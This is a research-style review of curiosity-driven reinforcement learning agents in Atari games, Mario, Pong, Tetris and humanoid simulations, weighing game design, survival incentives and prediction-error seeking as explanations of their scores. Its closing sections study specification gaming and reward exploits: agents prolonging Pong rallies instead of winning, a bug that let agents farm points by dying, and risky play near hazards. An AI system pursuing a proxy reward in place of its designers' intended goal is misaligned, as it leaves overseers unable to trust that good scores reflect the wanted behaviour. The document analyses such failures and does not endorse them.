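Costikyan (2013), in *Uncertainty in Games*, argues that games need uncertainty to hold a player's interest and that the struggle to master it is central to their appeal. His examples range from Super Mario Bros. to Monopoly and chess. His argument fits an agent that seeks out what it can't predict. But uncertainty in this broad sense includes things an agent could never learn to predict. A dice roll in Monopoly is as uncertain the thousandth time as the first, and it doesn't lead the player anywhere new.

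Hunicke, LeBlanc and Zubek (2004), in *MDA*, describe how a game's rules produce behaviour during play, and how that behaviour produces feelings in the player. One of the eight kinds of enjoyment they list is discovery, or "Game as uncharted territory". They name it among the pleasures of The Sims and Final Fantasy but not of Charades or the shooter Quake, so it is one aim among several. Their account of tuning is more relevant to the conjecture. Designers test a game on players, find where it goes wrong and adjust the rules. In a long game of Monopoly, for instance, the leader gets richer and the others lose interest, and a tax on rich players might keep the others competitive. Repeated tuning could plausibly remove long stretches in which nothing new happens, but Hunicke and colleagues don't claim that it does, or that new things should lie along the route to the goal.

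*Why We Play Games* (Lazzaro, 2004) gives some evidence against this view. Lazzaro's design firm watched 30 adults play their favourite games and interviewed 15 non-players. She distinguishes "Hard Fun", which comes from pursuing a goal through challenges matched to the player's skill, from "Easy Fun", which comes from curiosity and doesn't depend on a winning condition. Easy Fun entices players to linger, and a player who lingers isn't advancing. Still, Lazzaro lists Halo, Tetris and Civilization under both headings, so one game can offer both. Her study doesn't show whether the same parts of a game offer both, and she says it was not meant to produce statistically significant results.

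The last of the four works, *The role of Game Discourse Analysis and curiosity* (Wouters, van Oostendorp and colleagues, 2011), deals with back story and foreshadowing in "serious games", which people make for purposes such as teaching. To, Ali and colleagues (2016) explain in *Integrating Curiosity and Uncertainty in Game Design* that this approach links the order in which a game presents information to the player's curiosity. That supports the idea that designers can plan a sequence. But a hint about the plot works on someone who understands the story, and the 2018 agents received only small grey images.

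To and colleagues also give examples of designers putting new things both on and off the path to progress. In Halo 3, the sound of enemies arguing in the distance draws the player in the right direction through a complicated map. In Dragon Age: Origins, players can roam freely and find objects and places that have little to do with the main goal. In Pokémon Blue, some items don't appear on the map, so the most curious players search everywhere instead of heading straight for the visible ones. To and colleagues also suggest that designers provide side routes for very curious players. In such a game, a curiosity-only agent might spend much of its time away from the main route.

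Schmidhuber's theory gives a better reason to expect novelty and progress to coincide. His 2010 review treats fun as learning progress, meaning improvement in a learner's ability to predict or compress what it observes. On this account, a game stops being fun once the player can predict everything in it, and pure randomness is no fun either, because the player never gets better at predicting it. A designer who keeps adjusting a game until people enjoy it would then end up with a steady supply of things that are new but learnable, which is close to a curriculum. The 2018 agents earned reward for prediction errors rather than for improvement, but the difference matters less in a game whose surprises are mostly learnable.

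However, this is a theory of fun, not evidence about how designers work. It also fits only some of what Lazzaro's players told her. They wanted to figure things out, but some also liked the sound of shuffled cards or played games they disliked in order to be with friends.

### Changing how a game looks

Designers guide people with visual cues that an untrained agent can't understand, such as a ladder that looks climbable or fire that looks dangerous. The conjecture would be hard to defend if the 2018 agents had depended on these cues, because the agents began with no knowledge of ladders or fire.

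In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed the appearance of a simple platform game without changing its structure. In the game, a robot had to reach a princess. Forty people finished the original version in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version whose textures gave no clue to what anything was, and they took about two minutes and 6,500 presses. A curiosity-driven agent, using the 2017 method of Pathak and colleagues, needed about 4 million actions in each version.

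To study people in more detail, Dubey and colleagues built a larger game with a key and a door and recruited 120 players for each version.

| Version of the larger game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
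| Real objects hidden among coloured decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual knowledge about objects made useless | 20 minutes | 40 |

The larger game was too hard for the agent, so Dubey and colleagues tested it on altered versions of the small one. Plain blocks, decoys and disguised platforms did not significantly affect its performance, but it took nearly twice as many actions when platforms and ladders no longer resembled one another. They attributed this to the agent's type of neural network, which has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike.

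The agent's success therefore did not depend on most of the cues that help people. If game design helped the agent, it must have done so through the game's structure, such as where things were and what the agent had to do to reach them. This narrows the conjecture by Burda and colleagues, which should not be read as a claim that their agents understood a designer's hints.

The experiment can't show that the structure helped, because every version had the same structure. The agent also wasn't trained on curiosity alone, since it received a reward of 1 for finishing. Until it first reached the princess, it had only curiosity reward to learn from, but after that it had both. The averages cover five successful runs in each version, so they wouldn't show whether a new set of textures had made more runs fail.

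In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed how design can discourage exploration. They put a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space around the two figures. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that acted at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players used their knowledge of games to identify the goal, and they missed the hidden rewards. Dubey and colleagues didn't run a curious agent in this game, so it is unknown whether one would have done better than the random agent.

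### What low scores and rising scores can prove

Curiosity did worse than random play in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, so curiosity and score don't go together in every game people make. These two games don't refute the conjecture, which is about many games. Their implications depend on why the agent did badly. If the score had little to do with exploration, the game resembles the one with the bell. Atlantis could be like this, since random shots will sometimes hit a ship and an agent that has learned to predict explosions has less reason to fire, but Burda and colleagues don't report enough about its play to confirm this. If the agent explored badly, the low score is no evidence against the conjecture, because there may have been new things along the route to a high score that the agent didn't reach.

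The argument becomes circular if every success counts as a sign of good design and every failure as an exception, because no result could then count against the conjecture. A fairer test would ask people who hadn't seen the results to judge, from the rules and screens of each of the 48 games, whether players have to make progress to see something new and whether they earn points on the way. If the conjecture is right, these judgements should predict in which games the curious agents beat random play.

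Rising scores don't show that designers put new things where progress is either, because they could have other causes. An agent that avoids dying has more time to collect points, whatever the designer intended. In Breakout, the link between novelty and points comes from the basic rules. A designer's sequence of new content may explain how an agent crosses several levels of Mario, but curiosity also produced organised behaviour without such a sequence. The juggling agent learned to hit balls in an environment without levels, and the agent that controlled both paddles in Pong learned to keep up long rallies on a single screen.

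### An experiment that would separate the causes

The most direct test would use a single game and move the new things away from progress. Researchers could build a scrolling game like Mario that starts in the middle of a level, with mirror-image obstacles on each side. The agent would always earn points by travelling right, but the screen wouldn't show the score. Only the location of new scenery and enemies would change.

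| New content | Expected result if its location guides the agent |
|---|---|
| On the right only | The agent learns to pass the obstacles on the right, and its score rises |
| On the left only | It learns equally well on the left, and its score stays low |
| On both sides | It explores both sides, or different runs favour different sides |
| On neither side | It makes little lasting progress in either direction |

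The version with new content only on the left is the crucial one. If agents there became skilled at passing obstacles but scored badly, the location of new things would explain the high scores in the ordinary version. If they still went right, something else would have to explain those scores. Running a random agent in each version would show whether the controls favoured one direction. The experiment would also need more than the usual three runs.

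The researchers could then repeat all four versions with scrambled textures, as Dubey and colleagues did. If the conjecture is about structure, the agents should behave much the same, as long as similar objects still look similar. The two sides would also have to be equally deadly, or an agent might prefer one side because it survives longer there.

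## The view that staying alive explains much of the score

In many arcade games, the score keeps rising as long as the player survives. A player who survives three times as long has about three times as many chances to hit something, even with no better aim. Random play often ends early, so an agent that has learned only to avoid dying can outscore it. Curiosity-only agents beat random play in most of the 48 Atari games, and longer survival could explain much of that result regardless of where the designers put new things.

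It helps to split the score into two factors:

score = points per step × steps survived

Suppose a random agent scores 200 points in a game of 1,000 steps. A curious agent that scores 600 points in 3,000 steps earns points at the same rate, so survival accounts for the whole gain. If it scores 600 points in 1,000 steps, survival accounts for none of it. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues plotted episode length for eight Atari games and Mario, but they compared curious agents with random play only on score. In some games, separating the effect of survival from the rate of scoring would explain little. In Breakout, an agent both stays alive and breaks bricks by hitting the ball.

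Survival can't explain every result. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent could stay alive by waiting on the starting platform, where nothing attacks it, but it would score no points. The curiosity-only agents found more than half of the rooms in that game.

### How the end-of-episode signal leaks the task

The end-of-episode signal, often called "done", marks after each action whether the game is over. It affects how the learning algorithm estimates the return. At an ordinary step, the estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next observation:

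r_t + γ V(x_{t+1})

Here V is the value function. At game over, the algorithm drops the second term because no more reward can follow in that episode, so it values everything after death at zero.

If every step earns a positive reward, the agent learns to stay alive, because death leaves it with zero future reward, the worst possible outcome. Zero becomes the best possible outcome if every step earns a negative reward, and the agent then learns to end the game as quickly as it can. Burda and colleagues give Breakout as an example of the first case. They claim that a reward of +1 for each step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score, even though it contains no information about bricks or points, because longer games of Breakout have higher scores. They make this claim only for some Atari games and don't give the score such an agent reaches.

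Prediction-error curiosity falls under the first case because a squared error is never negative. A curiosity-only agent that receives the end-of-episode signal therefore has a reason to survive even if its reward has nothing to do with novelty. The 2017 Mario agent's reward stopped when it died, so its dodging could have come from the end-of-episode signal as much as from curiosity.

A researcher could test this view by giving an agent meaningless positive rewards and seeing whether it dodges enemies just as well. Pathak and colleagues ran a similar control in Doom, replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers drawn from several distributions. None of the agents reached the goal, which shows that the curiosity formula mattered for finding the way through the map. But episodes in that test ended only when the agent reached the goal or ran out of time, so the control can't show what random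 rewards would do in a game with enemies.

### Death as a return to the start

Burda and colleagues withheld the end-of-episode signal in the 2018 experiments. At game over, their algorithm added the discounted value of the next screen, the opening of a new game, as it did at any other step. The large-scale study describes death as "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring".

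An illustrative calculation shows how much an agent loses by dying under this rule. Suppose the agent has reached the frontier of what it knows and earns a curiosity reward of 1 per step there. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The start of the game is familiar and earns 0.1 per step. An agent that dies and needs n steps to get back to the frontier can expect:

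10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 100 × 0.99ⁿ

The first part is the small reward on the way back, and the second is the frontier, discounted by the delay.

| Situation | Value of staying alive | Value of dying |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-episode signal left in | 100 | 0 |
| Signal removed, 200 steps back to the frontier | 100 | about 22 |
| Signal removed, 20 steps back to the frontier | 100 | about 84 |
| Signal removed, start as rewarding as the frontier | 100 | 100 |

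The agent therefore avoids death only to the extent that restarting earns it less curiosity reward than continuing. It can even gain by dying. If the reward at the frontier fades to 0.05 per step, staying there is worth 5, while going back to the start is worth about 10. If the end-of-episode signal were left in, the agent would never gain by dying, however small the reward at the frontier became.

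In practice, the way back is often long. An Atari game runs at 60 frames per second and the agents held each action for four frames, so 200 steps take only about 13 seconds. An agent that dies several minutes into a game may need thousands of steps to return, and at a discount factor of 0.99 a reward that far off counts for almost nothing. Restarting is then worth about 10 in the example, so the agent still has a strong incentive to stay alive. With a higher discount factor, a short setback causes a smaller percentage loss. At 0.999, the frontier is worth 1,000 and restarting 200 steps away from it is worth about 837, a loss of 16%, compared with 78% at 0.99.

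Burda and colleagues report that their agents avoided dying. Their explanation is that death sends the agent back to an area it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, for example, the agent returns to the familiar full wall of bricks.

Removing the signal removes only one cause of survival, the information about the task that leaked in through the signal. Curiosity itself can still lead the agent to survive, which would raise the score in any game where points build up with time and the opening is dull, even if the designer had planned no sequence of new things. To measure this effect, researchers could train three agents on each game: one on curiosity without the signal, one on curiosity with it, and one on +1 per step alive with the signal. If the third agent matched the first across most of the 48 games, the scores would be weak evidence of exploration.

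### Why agents with less to lose explored more

The non-episodic return in the RND paper follows the same rule, since it continues past game over into the next game. Burda and colleagues explain its advantage with a player, Alice, who is attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. She will probably fail and get a game over, but finding the room would satisfy a lot of her curiosity. If Alice were an agent with an episodic return, a game over would reduce her future return to zero, which might make her too cautious. The actual penalty for her is replaying the beginning, which bores her by now.

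Suppose, in the earlier example, that the reward where Alice stands has faded to 0.2 per step, so that staying is worth 20. The secret room would be worth 100, and the reward at the start is still 0.1 per step. With an episodic return, the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. With a non-episodic return, the required success rate falls to about 10% if walking back after a failure takes 200 steps, and to about 2% if it takes 20.

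These thresholds matter because the agent learns a difficult manoeuvre by attempting it. An agent that stops trying at a success rate of 10% may never collect the experience that would raise the rate to 50%.

This fits the result in Montezuma's Revenge, where the non-episodic agents found more rooms and scored more points than the episodic ones. That result also counts against survival as the main explanation in that game, because the episodic agents had the stronger reason to stay alive. But Burda and colleagues didn't measure how often each kind of agent took risks, so the account of Alice is plausible but nobody has tested it directly. The non-episodic return also credits an action with discoveries it makes possible in later games, which could help exploration without making the agent any less cautious.

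When the agents also received the game score as a reward, they still reached more rooms with the non-episodic curiosity return than with the episodic one. The advantage was smaller, though, and the average score was about the same with either return. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score reward was enough to preserve useful behaviour.

The researchers kept the return for the game score episodic. If it were non-episodic, an agent could collect points near the start, die on purpose, collect the same points in the next game, and repeat this forever. The curiosity reward is harder to exploit this way because it fades as the same event recurs. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* describes a bug that accidentally made the score return non-episodic. The researchers found it only after wondering why the value function for the score looked periodic.

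### Reward at the moment of death

The arithmetic so far treats death as a step that earns nothing special. But four of the peaks in the RND paper's plot of the curiosity reward came when the agent lost a life, probably because dying produces screens the agent rarely sees. (At one of the four it also picked up an object, so that peak may not be due to the death.)

A peak of this kind matters little if the agent then has to restart far away. In the example where the walk back takes 200 steps, the agent loses about 78 by dying, and a peak of 5 barely changes that. But losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge usually doesn't end the game. The character reappears near where it died, and the RND agents' episodes continued until the last life was gone. If the walk back takes five steps, the agent loses only about 4.4 in the same units, and a peak of 5 would make dying worthwhile.

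The peaks should shrink with repetition, because the predictor network trains on the screens that follow a death. But an agent that gets better at surviving sees those screens less often, so they stay unfamiliar. Burda and colleagues describe the smaller peaks in the plot as relatively rare events that the agent had already experienced several times, so the reward had not disappeared after a few repetitions. Curiosity therefore pushes the agent towards some deaths and away from others, depending on where the game puts the player afterwards.

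### A humanoid whose episodes ended before it fell

Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) kept an early ending in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, where they trained a simulated humanoid robot with 20 controllable joints on prediction error alone. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps, or 10 seconds. If the robot's hips tilted more than 15° from upright, the simulation stopped before the robot could fall over.

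The agent spent roughly the first 2,000 of its 100,000 episodes, less than six hours of simulated time, learning to balance. It began to stumble forwards and backwards only after that. Groth and colleagues call this unsurprising. A longer episode gives the agent more steps in which to earn reward, so learning not to fall is the quickest way to raise its total.

The details of their reward make the link to survival even closer. They multiplied the squared prediction error by 10 and passed it through the tanh function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

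r = tanh(10 × error)

An error of 0.01 gives a reward of about 0.10, an error of 0.1 gives 0.76, and an error of 0.3 gives 0.995. An untrained model makes large errors almost everywhere. If most of its errors were above 0.2 or so, the agent would have received close to 1 on every step whatever it did, much like the +1 for each step alive in the Breakout example. The reward would have become higher for new movements than for familiar ones only later, as the model improved.

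The robot's balance is therefore poor evidence that curiosity alone teaches a body to stand. Groth and colleagues did not report results for the same robot without the early ending. Their timeline for the robot comes from a single run, although they write that recognisable behaviours emerged consistently. They cite the 2017 Mario work as showing that avoiding death is a natural by-product of curiosity when the reward is positive. This is true of an agent whose reward stops at death, but the 2018 agents also needed a dull starting point to learn to avoid death.

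### A reward for avoiding surprise

If survival is useful for many purposes, agents with quite different rewards should learn it. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested a reward close to the opposite of curiosity. The agent keeps a statistical model of everything it has observed in the current episode, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the new observation, so it gets more reward for familiar observations than for strange ones.

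In Tetris, for example, the model records how often each cell of the board has been full. If a cell has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty gives a reward of log 0.9, or −0.11, and finding it full gives log 0.1, or −2.30. The agent's total reward is the sum over all the cells. Because blocks keep arriving, the agent can keep the board familiar only by clearing rows.

Berseth and colleagues trained a surprise-avoiding agent on a small version of Tetris, with a board of 4 by 10 cells and pieces of three squares. It learned to play almost perfectly, without dying, and did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents trained on the two curiosity rewards from the 2017 and 2018 studies, forward-model error and RND, built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their scores got worse during training. In two Doom scenarios where enemies throw fireballs,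 the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge, while the curious agents did worse as training went on.

The time an agent needs to get back to interesting patterns after losing may explain why curiosity led to survival in Breakout but not in this version of Tetris. The small Tetris board has 40 cells and each piece fills three of them, so 13 pieces nearly fill it. An agent that loses can therefore see complicated patterns again after about a dozen pieces. In Breakout, the agent has to break many bricks one at a time before the wall looks unusual again.

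Berseth and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of environment. They call an environment unstable if disruptive events, such as falling blocks or enemy attacks, happen whatever the agent does. A curious agent can find plenty of novelty there without learning any skill, while an agent that avoids surprise has to act to keep things steady. In a stable environment, the surprise-avoiding agent can do nothing, but the curious one has to act to see anything new.

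They checked this by measuring how varied the agents' observations were in a few Atari games. In Assault and Space Invaders, the surprise-avoiding agent made the observations much less varied than random play did. In Gravitar and Berzerk, RND increased the variety by more than the surprise-avoiding agent reduced it. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games, but in Assault their agent hid on the left of the screen and became good at shooting ships. A reward for avoiding surprise can therefore produce good shooting in such a game, so good shooting is not a sign of curiosity in particular.

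### What it means that opposite rewards can both favour survival

Death suddenly changes what an agent observes, so a reward based on observations usually gives the agent some preference between living and dying. A curious agent can learn to survive because dying returns it to the opening screen, which is already too familiar. An agent that avoids surprise can also learn to survive, because an explosion or a full board is too strange. An observer therefore can't tell from survival alone which of these rewards an agent received.

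Curiosity rewards surprise relative to everything the agent has experienced in training, while the SMiRL reward penalizes surprise relative to the current episode only, so the two are not direct opposites. Berseth and colleagues found that they can work together. A humanoid trained to avoid surprise on a backwards-moving treadmill learned to walk better and stayed on longer when it was also rewarded for novelty. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent needed a novelty bonus to find a safe room, where it could avoid surprise for the rest of the episode.

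Their appendix shows that in Doom and Tetris, the opposite rewards led to similar behaviour only after the researchers changed what death did. In Doom, the surprise-avoiding agent at first learned to die as soon as possible, because a new game returned it to a familiar start, which the 2018 agents had stayed alive to avoid. It learned to dodge fireballs only after the researchers switched on "god mode", a setting in which the player can't be killed. In Tetris, it tended to end the game early by piling blocks into one tower, so they let each episode continue after a loss with a cleared board.

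The sign of the reward may have contributed. A log-probability in Tetris can't be higher than zero, so an agent whose return stops at game over gains by ending the game early. Burda and colleagues warned about this effect of negative rewards.

The robot tests give stronger evidence that avoiding surprise helps agents survive. Berseth and colleagues placed a simulated humanoid on a cliff edge, on the treadmill, and on a pedestal where objects hit it. Avoiding surprise reduced falls in all three tasks, and it still reduced them on the cliff and the pedestal when every episode had a fixed length. The curious agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, "maximizing the variety (and quantity) of falls".

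This seems to conflict with the humanoid that learned to balance in 2,000 episodes, but the two setups treated a fall differently. Groth and colleagues stopped the simulation at a tilt of 15°, so their agent never experienced the fall, and their reward was capped at 1 per step. In the cliff task, Berseth and colleagues counted a fall once the robot touched the ground or was five metres below the edge. A five-metre drop takes about a second, or 30 steps of their simulation, and the robot tumbles through unfamiliar positions as it falls. If their curiosity reward had no cap, those steps could yield more reward than many steps of standing still. Neither group tested this explanation, and the robots and learning algorithms also differed.

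### Survival as a means to more curiosity

None of the curiosity formulas contains a term for staying alive. Pathak and colleagues come closest to describing survival as a means to another end when they suggest that the Mario agent learned to dodge enemies "in order to remain curious". In the non-episodic setting, the value of survival equals the difference between the reward the agent can expect if it stays alive and the reward it can expect after a restart.

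The evidence therefore doesn't support a general tendency towards self-preservation in these agents. Agents trained with the same kind of reward kept the ball in play in Breakout, but let the board fill up in Tetris and, in the case of a humanoid, went over a cliff. An agent trained on curiosity will protect itself when dying would return it to something familiar. A researcher could weaken that behaviour without changing the reward formula by starting each new game where the last one ended.

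## The view that the agent pursues prediction error and the score is a by-product

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues describe the points their agent scored in Breakout as a by-product of seeking new patterns of bricks. This account can be tested in Pong but not in Breakout, where keeping the ball in play also raises the score. In Pong, the player again has a paddle to return a ball, but a point comes only when somebody misses, so an agent that kept the ball in play forever would never score.

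### Pong against the built-in opponent

In the ordinary Atari version of Pong, the agent plays against an opponent that follows fixed rules. Burda and colleagues tracked the length of the agent's games and its score, which is points won minus points lost. As training went on, the games got longer while the score levelled off. The researchers conclude that the agent "maximizes the number of ball bounces, rather than the reward". OpenAI writes that the agent "tried to prolong the game rather than win".

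The rules of Pong limit how much of an increase in game length can come from more points rather than longer ones. A game ends when one player reaches 21, so a game won by a margin of m contains 42 − m points, which is 21 points for a 21–0 result and 41 for 21–20. The number of points therefore can't double, and any increase in game length beyond a factor of two must come from longer points. If the margin stays at 15, for example, every game has 27 points, and a rise from 2,000 to 6,000 steps per game would mean that the average point had lengthened from 74 steps to 222.

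Long points don't prove that the agent passed up chances to win, though. If an agent gets better at returning the ball but never learns a shot that the opponent can't reach, its rallies will get longer, but it will still lose nearly all of them and its score will stay flat. The two curves therefore don't justify OpenAI's word "tried". Winning shots exist, since agents that receive the score as reward can learn to beat this opponent, but a curiosity-only agent may not have found them.

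Researchers could check this by saving the game state at many moments in a rally and trying different paddle movements from each one to see how often the agent could have won the point. An agent with poor aim should hit winning shots about as often as one that picks at random among the movements that return the ball, while an agent that has learned to prolong rallies should hit them less often.

### Why winning a point can cost as much as losing one

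The curiosity formula gives good reason to expect the agent to prolong rallies, because after every point, whoever won it, the game returns to a serve that the agent has seen thousands of times.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Say that each step of a rally earns a curiosity reward of 0.3 on average. After a point, the serve and the dull moments around it take 40 steps at 0.05 each, and then a new rally begins. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rally that never ends is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.99), or 30. If the next rally also goes on forever, the value just after a point is:

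0.05 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰)/(1 − 0.99) + 0.99⁴⁰ × 30 ≈ 21.7

| What happens | Change in score | Curiosity reward still to come |
|---|---|---|
| The rally continues | 0 | 30 |
| The agent wins the point | +1 | 21.7 |
| The agent loses the point | −1 | 21.7 |

Either way, the agent loses 8.3 when the rally ends. Its best policy is to return every ball to where the opponent can return it too.

The scoreboard complicates this, because the agent sees both players' totals and earns reward for a change it can't predict. An agent that usually loses has often seen the opponent's total go up but rarely its own, so winning a point may surprise it more than losing one. If the surprise is worth 2 for a point won and 0.5 for a point lost, the values of winning and losing a point become 23.7 and 22.2. The agent would now rather win a point than lose it, but it would still rather keep the rally going. It would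 prefer winning the point to rallying only if the surprise were worth more than 8.3, or about 28 steps of rallying, and the surprise would shrink as the agent won more often.

The training method helps preserve the agent's preference for rallies as they become familiar. In each batch of experience, Burda and colleagues rescaled the advantages, which are the amounts by which actions turned out better or worse than the value function predicted, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If practice cut the prediction errors in both rallies and serves to a tenth of their earlier size, the rescaled advantages would be about the same as before. Training would keep favouring rallies as long as they remained harder to predict than serves.

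### One agent playing both sides

Burda and colleagues wanted to know how much their agents' behaviour in games depended on having an opponent with a fixed strategy, so they used curiosity to train both players in two-player Pong. They describe this as two curious players, but the players shared the early layers of one network, which chose a pair of moves at every step. If each paddle can move up, move down or stay still, there are nine such pairs.

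The score doesn't show how well the agent plays when the same agent controls both sides, so the researchers measured episode length instead. The rallies grew longer until they broke the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. After a certain number of steps, the emulator began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agent's moves.

The plot of episode length jumps at this point because the emulator failed, not because the agent became more skilled, so only the climb before the jump is evidence of learning. Random colours are also hard to predict, and an agent that had reached them a few times might have kept rallies going partly to see them again. Burda and colleagues don't examine this possibility and report only that the change of colours "crashes the policy".

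In this version, a rally ended only when the agent itself missed, which rules out the explanation that the agent was too weak to beat its opponent. But the agent had nothing to win, so the result can't show that an agent would choose a rally over a victory. The evidence for that claim still comes from the games against the built-in opponent.

### Avoiding the serve or seeking the bounce

Curiosity-only agents can learn to avoid death because dying returns them to the start of the game, which they already predict well. The long rallies may have the same cause. On this reading, the agent hits the ball only because a miss brings back the serve, not because the bounces themselves attract it.

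In the calculation above, this reading explains the agent's behavior by the low reward of 0.05 during a serve, while the idea that the agent seeks out bounces explains it by the reward of 0.3 during a rally. The policy depends on the difference between the two rewards, so we can't tell from longer rallies which one matters more. Neither explanation involves points, so the score would be a by-product in both. They make different predictions for a game without the dull serve.

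The easiest measurement would be to record the curiosity reward at every step and compare it with the ball's movement. If the agent is seeking bounces, the reward should peak when the ball hits a paddle, because the ball's new direction depends on exactly where it hits. If the agent is only avoiding the serve, the reward should stay fairly even throughout the rally and drop after a point. Other researchers could make this recording with the training code that Burda and colleagues published, but the published videos aren't enough because they don't show the reward.

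Researchers could get a clearer answer by putting a wall behind each paddle in the two-player version of Pong, so that a missed ball bounces back into play and no serve follows. An agent that had only been avoiding serves would then have no reason to move its paddles to the ball. If hits themselves earn extra reward, the agent should still hit the ball more often than an agent that moves at random. The agents would need to be trained from scratch with the walls in place, since an agent trained in ordinary Pong might keep hitting the ball only because it had learned to do so there.

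The juggling robot from the same study doesn't settle the question, because Burda and colleagues don't explain what happened when it missed a ball. Its count of bounces rose during training, but if a miss reset the task, the agent had the same two possible reasons to keep hitting the ball.

### A good score in Bowling

Curiosity led the agent away from winning in Pong but to a high score in Bowling, where OpenAI reports that it played better than agents trained directly on the clipped score. OpenAI thinks the agent was drawn to the flashing of the scoreboard after a strike, which is difficult to predict. The agent may therefore have scored well for a reason unrelated to the aim of the game.

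If this guess is right, the agent learned to knock down all ten pins because the game's programmers made the scoreboard flash after a strike. If they had made it flash after a gutter ball instead, the same reward might have trained the agent to roll gutter balls. Researchers could test the guess by retraining the agent with the scoreboard hidden, or with the flashing moved to bad throws. OpenAI doesn't report either test.

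The guess also doesn't explain why the reward for the flashing light lasted. A light that flashes with a regular rhythm should become predictable after enough strikes, and the reward should then fade. Something about the flashing must have stayed hard for the forward model to predict, perhaps its timing relative to the few frames the agent sees, but OpenAI doesn't discuss this.

The comparison is also less impressive than it sounds because the curious agent beat agents trained on clipped rewards. Researchers often clip Atari rewards so that every gain counts as +1 and every loss as −1, which lets them use the same training settings in games with very different scores. In Bowling, a throw that adds nine points to the score then earns the same reward as one that adds a single point, so the agent has little incentive to aim for the whole set of pins. An agent trained on the full score might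 have done better than both the curious agent and the agents trained on clipped rewards.

### Unused keys and moving skulls in Montezuma's Revenge

One weakness of the Pong evidence is that the agent may never have learned to win. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the agents trained on RND alone had clearly learned to score. Burda and colleagues explain in the RND paper that these agents no longer scored reliably once picking up the same objects had become repetitive. An agent that had come to treat points as its goal would have kept collecting the keys, because they were worth as many points as before.

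Lost skill could also have contributed. A policy that trains on new rooms for long enough may get worse at reaching an old key, even if the key would still be rewarding. To distinguish lost skill from lost incentive, researchers could start rewarding an agent for score after its score had dropped. If the score returned to its old level almost at once, the agent had kept the skill and lost only the incentive.

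Burda and colleagues also saw a behaviour they call "dancing with skulls" in agents that received the game score as well as the curiosity reward. Once such an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often spent its time around dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game.

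These agents also received the score as a reward, so they don't show what curiosity does alone. Their behavior is still informative from the point when they expected few further points, because curiosity was then the main reward left to gain. The researchers could identify that moment because the agents had a separate value function for each reward.

Once the points ran out, the agent also had less to lose by dying. Only the curiosity return continued past game over, so dying before then would have lost the agent any points it still expected. With no more points to expect, it would lose only the time needed to get back to something interesting. Playing near a skull was therefore a reasonable policy, even though it looks reckless.

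Burda and colleagues suggest tentatively that dangerous situations stay rewarding because they are hard to get into, so the agent has seen them less often than safe ones and the predictor network has had less training on them. But a moving skull also produces many different combinations of positions on the screen, which might keep the reward high even if the skull were harmless. Researchers could compare an ordinary skull with one that looks and moves the same but can't kill the player. If the agent stopped approaching the harmless skull much sooner, that would support the explanation based on rarity. The present evidence comes from watching the agents play, and nobody counted how often they entered dangerous situations.

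### Whether these cases are specification gaming

A proxy is a quantity that an agent optimises in place of another, and optimising the proxy may not optimise the other quantity. When it doesn't, the result can be specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of their examples is a student who gets the right answers by copying another student's homework, without learning anything.

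The definition requires an intended outcome, which makes the Pong case hard to classify. Burda and colleagues never asked the agent to win, and their discussion lists the long rallies among the "useful behaviours" that curiosity produced. By that standard, the agent did what it was rewarded for, and the researchers were happy with it.

However, Burda and colleagues also argue that designing a reward by hand for every environment takes too much work, and they hope that training in environments without such rewards will improve performance on tasks people care about. Anyone who uses curiosity this way is treating prediction error as a proxy for useful skill, and Pong shows that this proxy can fail. The agent had the same objective in Breakout and Pong, but in Breakout its score rose, so it looked as if it was trying to score. The difference became visible only in Pong, where keeping the ball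 in play and winning required different shots.

How a case counts therefore depends on which outcome the designers wanted:

| Intended outcome | Long rallies in Pong | Strikes in Bowling | Keys left behind in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score | No | Yes | No |
| Skill at handling objects | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the agent stops using it |
| Continual discovery of new things | Doubtful | No, if the flashing explains them | Yes, while there are new rooms within reach |

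A similar case shows how much the designers' intention matters. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list to which anyone can submit cases, includes a 2017 agent that also bounced the ball back and forth in Pong. Its reward came from a network trained to predict human preferences, and the network wrongly rewarded the bouncing. The two agents would look much alike on the screen, but the 2017 researchers meant their reward to represent what people wanted, so the long rallies were a failure by their standard.

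An April 2024 copy of the list has 62 entries, none of them an agent trained on curiosity alone. In many entries, the intended outcome is obvious. For example, a boat was supposed to finish a race but instead went in circles hitting the same targets. The list depends partly on what people submit, so the absence of the curious Pong agent doesn't show whether it belongs there.

AI safety writers didn't necessarily treat the 2018 work as a warning when it appeared. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, published a contributor's summary that calls RND "an important step forward for curiosity-driven agents". The summary mentions the attraction of unpredictable things as a flaw in the earlier method. It doesn't mention Pong or the play near skulls, or discuss the possibility that an agent could score well while pursuing a different objective.

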